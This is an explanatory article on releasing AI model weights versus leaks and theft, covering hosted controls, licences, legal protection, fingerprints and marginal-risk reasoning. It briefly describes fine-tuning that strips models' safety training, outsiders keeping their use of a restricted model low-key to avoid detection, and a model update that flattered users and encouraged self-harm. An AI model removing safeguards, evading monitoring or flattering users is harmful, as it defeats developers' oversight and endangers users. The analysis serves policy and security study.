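# Controlled release of AI model weights compared with leaks and theft

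## Model weights, releases and leaks

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs the model on a very large number of examples and gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs are close to the ones the developer wants. The weights are stored in one or more files, which can be copied like any other files. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers, sell access to the model, and face the risk that someone will copy the weights without permission.

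A controlled release is any authorised release of weights that comes with conditions, documentation or safeguards (measures against misuse). A leak makes weights available beyond the authorised holders without the developer's permission. Theft means taking weights by intrusion or by abuse of an insider's position. A thief may keep the weights secret or publish them, and a theft followed by publication is also a leak. Whether a controlled release does less harm than a leak depends partly on what a holder can do with a copy and on which of the developer's controls stop working once a copy exists elsewhere.

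### What a copy makes possible

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on openly available weights that the weights encode what a model has learned but are only one part of it. Another part is the architecture, which determines which calculations the computer performs and in what order. A small program called the inference code carries out those calculations. Training also requires data and training code, but running the finished model requires neither. Someone with the weights and working inference code can therefore run the model on their own computer or a rented one, without sending any requests to the developer.

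Running a copy of a leading AI model costs far less than developing one, though the biggest models are still too expensive for most individuals to run. Development costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the weights need 11 chips, and the working memory for the longest inputs (another 123 gigabytes) raises the total to 12. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the price the paper used in early 2025, the chips cost $300,000, before servers and electricity. Rounding each weight to fit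 in one byte cuts the minimum to eight chips, or $200,000. Small models need much less hardware, and some with eight billion weights run on a personal computer.

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can also change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on a relatively small set of new examples, which NTIA notes takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a model from scratch. A clinic can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can adapt one to their language. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Researchers call such changes "tampering" when they make safeguards fail.

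An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to release, puts such models at the centre of the debate on openness because others can reuse and adapt them. Most are not open source, though people often call them that. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers usually hold back the training data and training code, and that open-source software normally comes with a licence that places few restrictions on users. Meta released inference code for its Llama models but no training code, and the licence restricts use. The research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM with its data and code, but that licence also limits what users may do. The distinction matters to researchers who want to reproduce a model or trace a flaw to its source, but it matters much less for misuse, which does not require the training data.

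### Controls over a hosted model

With hosted access, people use a model on servers run by the developer or a partner and never receive the weights. They reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests. Because every request passes through the host's servers, the host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity and investigate abuse. It can also revoke a user's access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Toh and Jain (2026), who argue against open weights for the most capable systems, list these powers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, and the list is not in dispute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who want better safety tools for open models, give much the same list in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and add checks on customers'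 identity.

None of these controls works on a copy running on somebody else's hardware. A developer may ship an input or output filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call it trivial for the holder to switch off. The developer may publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a user who likes the flaw will keep the old one. If someone uses the copy for fraud, the developer has no logs to trace that person. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that marks identifying text or images as AI-generated have the same weakness, because a host can add them to every output but the holder of a copy can leave them out. Whatever the developer trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, does stay in the copy until somebody tampers with it.

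A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control only over the copies other people hold. If it also hosts the model, it keeps every control over its own servers, but a user it bans there can download the weights instead.

Hosting does not give complete control either. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through an API, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect the attack and revoke the fine-tuned model, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. They are right about revocation, but it helps only if the provider notices the attack in time, and detection is less certain. Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training data among the unsolved problems of fine-tuning services.

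### Five ways in which access spreads

New people can gain access to a model in five ways, which news coverage tends to confuse. In a gated download (second row below), the developer gives the weights only to approved applicants who accept its terms.

| Event | Who holds a copy | Who knows | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised open release | Anyone who downloads it | Everyone knows of the release; nobody has a full list of users | No |
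| Gated download | Approved applicants | The developer, which has their names | In part: it can stop further downloads and end a licence, but cannot be sure that recipients delete their copies |
| Public leak | Anyone who finds the files | The public, and the developer once it notices | No; takedown requests only make copies harder to find |
| Secret theft | The thief, and whoever buys or receives the files | Possibly the thief alone | No, short of finding every copy |
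| Unauthorised use of a hosted model | Nobody new | The users, and the developer if it detects them | Yes for future use; outputs already obtained stay with the users |

A single recipient can turn a gated download into a public leak, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The developer's list of recipients may then help an investigation, but it won't help get the files back.

Leaked weights may also lack safeguards that a developer would include in a release. Developers save versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and an early checkpoint may predate the safety training. Someone who copies files without permission takes whichever checkpoint they can access. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect stolen weights to pose risks like those of open-weight models, but potentially without any of the mitigations. They add that thieves face none of the legal, commercial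 and reputational pressures that push a company to deploy its model safely.

Secret theft is the hardest of the five to study. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a theft would leave no public record if the thief kept quiet and the victim never noticed.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a much smaller loss for the developer than a leak of the weights, though the two can look alike in headlines. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was investigating a report that outsiders had used Mythos, a model it had offered only to selected companies because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the outsiders got in through a contractor's systems and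 that Anthropic had found no compromise of its own. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group gave the model only simple jobs, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut them out. Anthropic could not have monitored or shut out people running their own copy of the weights.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities, belongs in none of the five rows. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing". Whether or not that description is fair, a company that distils a model never receives its weights. It ends up with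 a different model, which may match the original in some tasks and fall short in others.

### Irreversibility

A developer can publish closed weights later but cannot close them again once they are public. Tse and colleagues regard this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk management. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary in the range of access options at the point where weights become public.

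Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, grew to more than three million a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it and published a better one, but existing copies would have kept working.

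Removing model weights from public sites still has some effect. Bengio and colleagues consider it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones, who can find a copy uploaded elsewhere. File-sharing networks make removal less effective. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server from which anyone could delete it. Very large models are easier to restrict. NTIA observes that their users tend to depend on commercial data centres, and legal demands can be directed at those centres.

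The asymmetry is an argument for waiting when a developer does not know how dangerous a model is, because more testing may show how dangerous it is and the developer can still publish later. But in the meantime, outside researchers cannot examine the model, and people who cannot afford to train their own go without. Withholding the weights also preserves the option to publish only while they stay secure. If someone steals and publishes them in June, a developer that planned to decide in September can no longer choose whether to release them or which checkpoint becomes public.

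### Two meanings of staged release

Staged release is the usual way to act on this asymmetry without keeping a model closed permanently. In general, developers widen access in steps, with a chance to stop between them. According to NTIA, the pauses between steps give researchers time to study the model's safety, and any problems can surface before more people get access. However, the term covers two rather different procedures.

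In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, publishing four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. It watched for misuse of the smaller versions before it published the largest. A developer using this approach cannot recall a size once it is published, and keeps control only of the larger sizes it has not yet released. Monitoring the smaller models also gives only indirect evidence about the larger ones, since people may find no harmful use for a small model and several for a big one.

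More recent writers usually mean widening access to one model over time. Bengio and colleagues describe releasing a model to progressively larger groups. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that went first to vetted security partners, then to users of a hosted service, and finally to the public as weights. (Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, co-wrote their framework.) Testers examine the same model that the developer may later publish, and the developer can reverse every hosted step but not the release of the weights. The early steps still cannot reveal everything about the model, because people with hosted access have fewer ways to tamper with it than people who hold its weights.

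### Three comparisons

Arguments about release often slide between three comparisons, and a good answer to one of them can be a bad answer to another.

Outsiders get the model weights in both a release and a leak, so a comparison of the two is about how they get them. The developer's choices affect which checkpoint outsiders get, what safeguards and instructions come with it, and how much warning everyone else has.

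Whether outsiders should have the weights at all depends on how a release compares with secure closure. This comparison weighs the release's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, against the benefits that closure gives up. Even convincing evidence that a planned release would do less harm than a leak does not by itself justify the release, because no leak occurs under secure closure. People who argue that the weights "will get out anyway" are trying to connect the comparison with a leak to the comparison with closure, and they need to estimate how likely a leak is.

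Once weights have leaked publicly, the developer can no longer keep them closed, so the case for an official release depends on what it would change. It could bring documentation, a licence and a corrected model. It could also enlarge the audience. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model being available and people having the hardware, skill and convenient software to use it, and an official release with good instructions may draw in people who would never have got a leaked copy to work. Much also depends on exactly what leaked. If it was an early checkpoint or a smaller model, publishing the finished one gives outsiders something new, and the developer is again choosing between releasing weights and keeping them secure. The same choice applies after a secret theft, because publication would give everyone access to weights that only the thief had obtained.

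## Ways to release weights, and what licences, documents and safeguards can enforce

A developer has several options between keeping weights on its own servers and publishing them on the first day. Each step towards publication lets outsiders do more with the model and leaves the developer fewer ways to stop them.

### The options, from most control to least

A provider can offer hosted access to anyone who accepts its terms. Z.AI's *Terms of Use* treat using the service as acceptance, even if the person never clicks a button. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, companies that use Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud agree not to train competing models with them or reverse engineer the service. A provider can enforce such terms without going to court by closing the account, but it may not notice a breach. Solaiman and colleagues point out that outsiders can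 steal the keys that identify a customer, and they cite attacks that extract information about a model through its API.

Trusted access is hosted access for users the developer has vetted, such as security companies. They may get a model that the public cannot use, or a version that refuses fewer requests. Trusted access suits abilities that help both attackers and defenders, because defenders can use them first. This stage of the GLM-5.3 release lasted two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The developer has to trust its partners' security as well as their intentions. For example, the outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos gained access through a contractor.

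Outside auditors can test a model more thoroughly if they hold the weights themselves, because they can fine-tune it on harmful examples and alter its internal activity while it runs. Tse and colleagues consider this access necessary for audits before an open release, since attackers will be able to do the same things. Only a few people need a copy, but each copy gives thieves another target, and a small institute may protect its computers less well than the developer does. The developer can avoid sending copies by having the auditors work on its own machines, though this makes them somewhat less independent.

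Casper and colleagues describe three ways to give users part of a model, or a restricted form of it, rather than a copy they can run freely. In split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and the developer's server runs the rest. They have to exchange data at every step, which slows the model down. Attackers can easily reconstruct the server's layers if the model is small, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as models grow. Hardware locking ties the weights to particular secure chips, which many users would not have. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion.

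A developer can gate a model on Hugging Face so that visitors must log in, accept the developer's conditions and request access before downloading it. A demonstration page there, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, shows this procedure with manual review of each request. Approved users can do everything that holders of open weights can do, including fine-tuning the model in private. The gate fails if an applicant lies or, as happened with LLaMA, passes the files on.

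Hosting a model before publishing its weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, gives the developer time to see how people use it. If the host offers fine-tuning during this period, Casper and colleagues expect it to leave the training data unrestricted so that it can observe realistic misuse while it can still change its plans. But an attacker who knows that the weights are coming can wait for them, so little misuse during the trial is weak evidence about what people with serious plans will do. A hosted trial can also serve as publicity rather than as a safety measure. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Z.AI first offered a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, free under the name Ox-Alpha without revealing who had made it. Days of speculation followed and built interest in the release.

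Immediate open release gives everyone access to the weights at once, so a developer that has missed a danger has no earlier stage to return to. The cost of hardware still keeps many people from running the model. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the full model at 1,508 gigabytes and the most heavily compressed version, which is clearly lower in quality, at 217. He argues that an attacker with the hardware to run it could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so the release helps attackers less than headlines suggest. His point about cost is fair, but he also notes that no provider can block a model that people host themselves. This is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Cornelißen mentions a software maintainer whose commercial model had just refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own code.

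### Licences from research-only to permissive

A developer that releases weights can attach a licence. Meta distributed the first LLaMA in 2023 under a licence for non-commercial research. GLM-130B, a Chinese model from 2022, had the same type of licence. Its text, catalogued in ScanCode LicenseDB, bars users from copying, modifying or distributing the model "for any commercial, military, or illegal purposes", and from using it to undermine China's national security or harm the public interest. A company can easily tell whether its use is commercial, but it would have much more trouble deciding what harms the public interest, especially if it is outside China.

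Other licences allow commercial use with restrictions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and it banned certain uses for everyone. The Chinese developer MiniMax set stricter terms for its M2.7 model. BestHub, a site for software developers, quotes a definition of commercial use that covers anything "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Read literally, this stops a programmer from running M2.7 on her own machine to write code for a commercial product, and developers disagreed about whether MiniMax intended that. Ollama, which helps people run open models, obtained a commercial licence before it offered M2.7 on its cloud service.

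Some licences are carelessly drafted. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, wrote a licence for its earlier GLM-4 model, and one English copy describes the rights granted as both "irrevocable" and "revocable". Users cannot tell from it whether the company may withdraw those rights.

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and sell the weights as long as they keep the copyright notice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found such licences on 61.4% of the top 500 models, with Apache 2.0 on 223 and MIT on 63. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not allow them to discriminate between fields of activity, so a developer that picks a permissive licence cannot use it to ban particular uses, even harmful ones.

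Brand and Lambert see Western and Chinese developers moving in opposite directions on licensing in 2026. Google and Meta have switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the licences for some of the strongest Chinese models have become more restrictive. Companies that sell hosting or fine-tuning of Kimi K3 need a commercial agreement with its developer, and MiniMax M3's licence has a revenue threshold and a list of prohibited uses.

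GLM-5.3 is part of the same trend. Z.AI published its predecessor, GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence but wrote a new licence for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze, found that the new licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition, which Brand and Lambert quote. The condition applies if the licensee or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business, and the licensee and all its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. The licensee then "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use of the model or anything derived from it. Z.AI "reasonably" determines the review's scope and method.

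According to noze, a "Model as a Service" business lets other people run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere, and products with the model built into particular features. Amazon and Microsoft would therefore need a review, because they host models for customers and earn far more than $10 billion a year. The condition covers every commercial purpose, so they would need one even to use GLM-5.3 as a coding assistant for their own staff. A small hosting company would not need a review, even if its customers were very dangerous.

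Z.AI did not specify in the condition what it will examine, although a rejected company could cite the word "reasonably" to contest the decision. Brand and Lambert add that the licence does not define "affiliates". The Chinese version uses a term defined in Chinese law, but they expect the uncertainty to deter some companies.

### Whom a licence binds

A licence can work as a contract, which binds only the people who accepted it. It can also work as permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. Copyright applies to everyone, including people who have never seen the licence. Someone who downloads leaked weights from a stranger has made no contract with the developer. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can sue this person for copying them without permission; otherwise, the developer needs some other legal ground.

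A licence may not bind even people who download the official release. *Current Model Cards* cites a 2002 ruling in which a court refused to enforce click-through terms. People who pass a model on can also leave out its licence conditions. Phala's *GLM-5.3-W4AFP8*, a compressed version of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, carries an MIT label although the original does not have an MIT licence. The label probably doesn't cancel Z.AI's condition, but a company that relied on the label would not know that it needed a security review.

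No settled precedent establishes whether copyright protects model weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it may well not under current American law. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automatic process sets the values of the weights. The weights are also functional, and copyright protects expression rather than the way something works.

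Copyright protects programs, and people who download weights copy the entire file, just as people who pirate a program do. *The Mirage* answers this objection by arguing that a program's machine-readable version mostly comes from code that a person wrote, while weights have no such human-written original. Its argument seems stronger, but it is still a prediction about what courts will decide.

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) considers whether model weights are a compressed version of the training data. If they are, the copyright in that data also covers the weights. This would be little help to most developers, because other people own much of the data and would then have a claim against the developer. The weights might instead count as a derivative work, which is a new work based on older ones but original in its own right. The paper leaves open whether choosing the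 data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make a developer the author.

A copyright claim can be useful even if no court has tested it, because websites often remove files after receiving a copyright notice. Meta sent such notices after the LLaMA leak.

Trade-secret law suits closed weights better than copyright does, since it doesn't require a human author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can qualify as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can sue the thief, as well as anyone who acquires the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that another person obtained it improperly. A company that bought stolen weights would therefore take a serious legal risk.

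Trade secret protection weakens as a leak spreads. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had republished a program for decrypting DVDs. The program had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer a secret. Leaked weights that thousands of people have downloaded could lose protection in the same way, though the developer could still sue whoever leaked them. An official open release ends secrecy immediately. A gated download may end it too, if the developer approves applicants freely and doesn't require them to keep the files confidential.

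### Documents, filters, checksums and fingerprints

A developer can also publish material that helps people use a model safely or check where a copy came from, but leaked copies lack most of this material.

| Material | What it adds | Does a leaked copy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and test reports | Information about the model's abilities, limits and tests | Only if someone leaks them too, or the developer has published them for the same model |
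| Filters for inputs and outputs | A way to block harmful requests and answers | Usually not, though the holder can add another developer's filter |
| Official checksum | Proof that the files match the developer's version | No, unless the developer has published one for the same files |
| Fingerprint in the weights | A way to identify the model or a particular copy | Yes, if the developer added it before the leak |

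Model cards, which describe a model and its test results, vary widely. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI states that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected, and gives results on 16 benchmarks. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within a two-hour budget, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Footnotes explain the test conditions. Z.AI adjusted the budget for each model's speed to avoid putting slower models at a disadvantage, so the two hours are not clock time, as noze points out.

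With this detail, outsiders can repeat or dispute the tests, and defenders can see what sort of attacks to prepare for. Attackers can also see what the model is good at. But the card reports no tests of whether GLM-5.3 refuses harmful requests, or of how easily someone could remove those refusals.

Many other developers report even less. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned curating the training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with its model, gpt-oss, and none of the ten described a staged release or a method for tracing copies. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have taken a measure without mentioning it. But downloaders can use only the information a developer publishes, so an authorised release may come with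 little more safety information than a leak.

Some developers publish a classifier, a separate model that flags harmful inputs or outputs. It saves an honest company the work of building its own.

A checksum is a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the checksum changes, so users can check their copy against the official checksum before running the model. Model hosting sites also keep identifiers for exact versions. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists 141 weight files and an identifier for the current version of the whole collection. People who download leaked weights usually have nothing to compare them with, and somebody may have added a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The developer could publish a checksum for the leaked files to expose altered copies, but that would confirm the leak was genuine. An official checksum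 also can't verify legitimate modified versions, because even harmless compression changes the checksum.

Fingerprints are more useful after a leak because they can remain in the weights when they are copied. Casper and colleagues describe methods that add a faint pattern to the weights or train the model to show unusual behaviour that the developer can recognise. Some can identify a single copy, so a developer that gave each approved applicant a slightly different version could find out who had leaked it. However, tests of marks that label a model's outputs found that compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model can make the marks undetectable.

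Other methods need no mark. They compare two sets of weights to estimate whether one model descends from the other, which could help a developer prove that a company had used its model in breach of the licence. Most of these tests require access to the suspect model's weights, which a company with something to hide would not volunteer. The tests also work poorly on models merged from several others. Checking every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons.

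### Companies and attackers

Companies that care about their reputation have reasons to obey even a doubtful licence, since a lawsuit is expensive even if they win. Ollama asked MiniMax for permission, and noze advises companies to record GLM-5.3's extra condition in their compliance registers, although it will affect very few of them. A large cloud company would be similarly reluctant to host weights it knew were stolen, which limits the reach of a leaked model that is too big for most people to run themselves. After an official release, customers can rent the model from a reputable host within days. Z.AI's condition could slow this down, but only at the largest hosts.

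None of these measures stops a determined attacker, who can use a false name, ignore the licence, switch off the filters and run the model in private. A fingerprint may help identify the model afterwards, but only if investigators can examine the copy or enough of its outputs. To prevent misuse, the developer has to keep the attacker from getting the files or make sure the model lacks the dangerous ability. Otherwise, it has to hope that the attacker cannot afford the hardware or that the safeguards trained into the weights are hard to remove.

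Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. Ordinary users rarely know how to remove safeguards, and licences and concern for their reputations may restrain nearly everyone who does. But if a single professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

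## When a controlled release does less harm than a leak

A controlled release does less harm than a leak if the developer prevents more harm by choosing the checkpoint, documenting the model and warning defenders than the larger audience adds. Whether it also does less harm than keeping the weights closed depends on how likely a leak is.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds. Some attackers could manage without the new model, so its worst possible use overstates this risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. The assessor specifies who might attack and how, examines the existing risk, examines the existing defences, gathers evidence of what the open weights add, analyses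 how hard it is to defend against that addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most cases. That finding concerns the evidence in early 2024, when models were much weaker, so it doesn't show that releases are safe now.

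NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and less capable models, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA adds that distributing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. It also notes that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive too late.

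How much harm a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. gpt-oss added little compared with those open models, but it would have added much more compared with the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use.

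### Release, closure and the chance of a leak

A simple calculation can combine these harms with the chance of a leak. Let secure closure, in which nobody outside ever gets the weights, be worth 0. Let R be the net value of a release, meaning its benefits minus its marginal harm, and let K be the net value of a public leak. If the developer keeps the weights closed, they leak with probability p. Closure is then worth p × K, and release is better when

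R > p × K.

As an invented example, suppose the value of a release, R, is −4 and the value of a leak, K, is −10, so a release does harm, but less than a leak. Releasing the weights is then better than keeping them closed only if the probability of a leak, p, is above 0.4.

| Choice | Chance of a leak | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Not applicable | R | −4 |
| Closure with weak security | 0.5 | 0.5 × −10 | −5 |
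| Closure with better security | 0.2 | 0.2 × −10 | −2 |
| Gated download | 0.5 | 1 + (0.5 × −10) | −4 |

A developer with weak security would do less harm by publishing the model. It would do even less harm by improving its security, unless the improvement had a downside greater than 2 on the same scale. The gated download has a benefit of 1 because approved researchers can use the weights, but their copies raise the chance of a leak to 0.5. It is therefore also worse than keeping the model closed with better security. A release is better than a leak in every row, so that comparison cannot determine whether the developer should release the model.

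If R is positive, release is better than closure whatever the chance of a harmful leak. If R is below K, perhaps because an official release would reach many more people, closure is better even if a leak is certain. If R is between K and zero, release is better only if the chance of a leak exceeds R divided by K. Releasing a very dangerous model is therefore harder to justify than it might seem, because a release may do nearly as much harm as a leak if attackers can easily remove the model's safeguards. With R at −9 and K at −10, for example, the developer would need to be more than 90% sure of a leak to justify publishing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, such as one with expert-level knowledge of viruses.

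If similar models are already public, a release or leak adds less harm, but it also adds less benefit, so an estimate that discounts the harm should discount the benefit too. Suppose the −4 consists of a benefit of 2 and a harm of 6. If a rival has published a similar model that halves the marginal harm of both a release and a leak, R rises to −1 and K to −5, and the required chance of a leak falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the rival's model also halves the marginal benefit, R is −2 and the required chance returns to 0.4.

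The developer's own interests can distort these estimates. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, observes that a company selling hosted access earns revenue from keeping its weights closed even if closure protects nobody. Such a company has a reason to exaggerate the harm of release. A company that publishes weights to attract users to its products has a reason to play that harm down, because other people suffer much of the harm from misuse.

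### After a leak or a theft

Once weights have leaked publicly, p no longer matters. The developer in the example is at −10 and cannot get back to 0, or even to −4, because other people already hold the leaked checkpoint. Much of the harm is beyond its control. Releasing a corrected, documented version might bring benefits worth 2 and attract new users who do harm worth 0.5. That would improve the total to −8.5, so an official release would be worthwhile.

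This reasoning is weaker soon after a leak, when only a few people may have found the files and an official release would itself cause much of the spread. It also requires the official model to be about as capable as the leaked one. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights a few months after the LLaMA leak. Llama 2 was a new model, so Meta could not assume that the leak had already done any harm the release might cause.

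After a secret theft, the developer has more to protect than after a public leak, because most people still don't have the model. Suppose a secret theft is worth −3. If the −4 for a release already includes whatever the thief would do, releasing the weights is worse, because it gives the model to people the thief would not have supplied. But the thief might publish the weights later, which would bring the full −10. With these numbers, an official release is better if the chance of that is greater than one in seven.

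Commey considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model through theft, its own research or a foreign release. Withholding the developer's model then does not change what the state can do, but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. An open release with safeguards is better if its yearly gains for defence and other uses, minus the added misuse by less capable attackers, exceed the yearly equivalent of the lasting harm from being unable to recall the weights. With the paper's illustrative values (a one-off harm of 0.38 and a discount rate of 0.35), the net gain has to exceed about 0.13 a year. The case for release is respectable here, but it depends on the state having an adequate substitute, and a stolen early checkpoint might not be one.

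### Equal access for defenders

Several arguments for release are reasons to set R or p higher. One is that publication gives defenders the same tools as attackers. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter that many technology companies signed in July 2026, compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. The security argument is strongest where well-funded attackers can already steal, build or buy a capable model while small organisations cannot.

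Commey calculates the effect of a release by assuming that a group obtains an adequate substitute for a closed model at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that the group still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so a release adds that fraction of the model's usefulness to the group's expected capability. The paper uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, a release would add 0.39 of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 0.50 for the defenders, who would otherwise have waited longer for a substitute.

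However, opportunistic attackers, who would never have stolen or built a model, gain the most. Their λ is close to zero, so they get nearly the full value of 1. Differences in how useful the model is to each side can also reverse the result. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so a release helps attackers more than defenders (0.68 against 0.61).

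Whether access helps defenders also depends on what they are defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why publicity often works well for software flaws. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Many viruses have no such quick fix, and HIV still has no vaccine. Fraud can also be difficult to prevent. Criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone, and a software patch cannot change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

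Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the industry letter on the company's behalf. He rejects a ban on open weights but disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests before release to settle the question. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* looks to protections outside the model, such as synthetic biology companies' controls on dangerous ingredients. Such controls would reduce the harm from both releases and leaks, but they don't require every defender to have the weights, and they would miss an attack that used ordinary materials.

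So the equal-access argument is much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. Even in cybersecurity, defenders may not need a public release. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, hosted models refused to analyse the attackers' real commands, so Hugging Face staff ran a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey suggests that emergency teams could keep an approved but unpublished model on their own computers, or that hosts could offer them a monitored emergency mode. Neither option would help the thousands of small organisations that no approval scheme reaches, and for them the argument for open weights is still a good one.

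### Time to patch

If defenders take longer than attackers to make use of a model, giving it to both on the same day favours the attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and build a working exploit. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this race in weekly rounds, with estimates of how likely each side is to complete each step using a given AI model.

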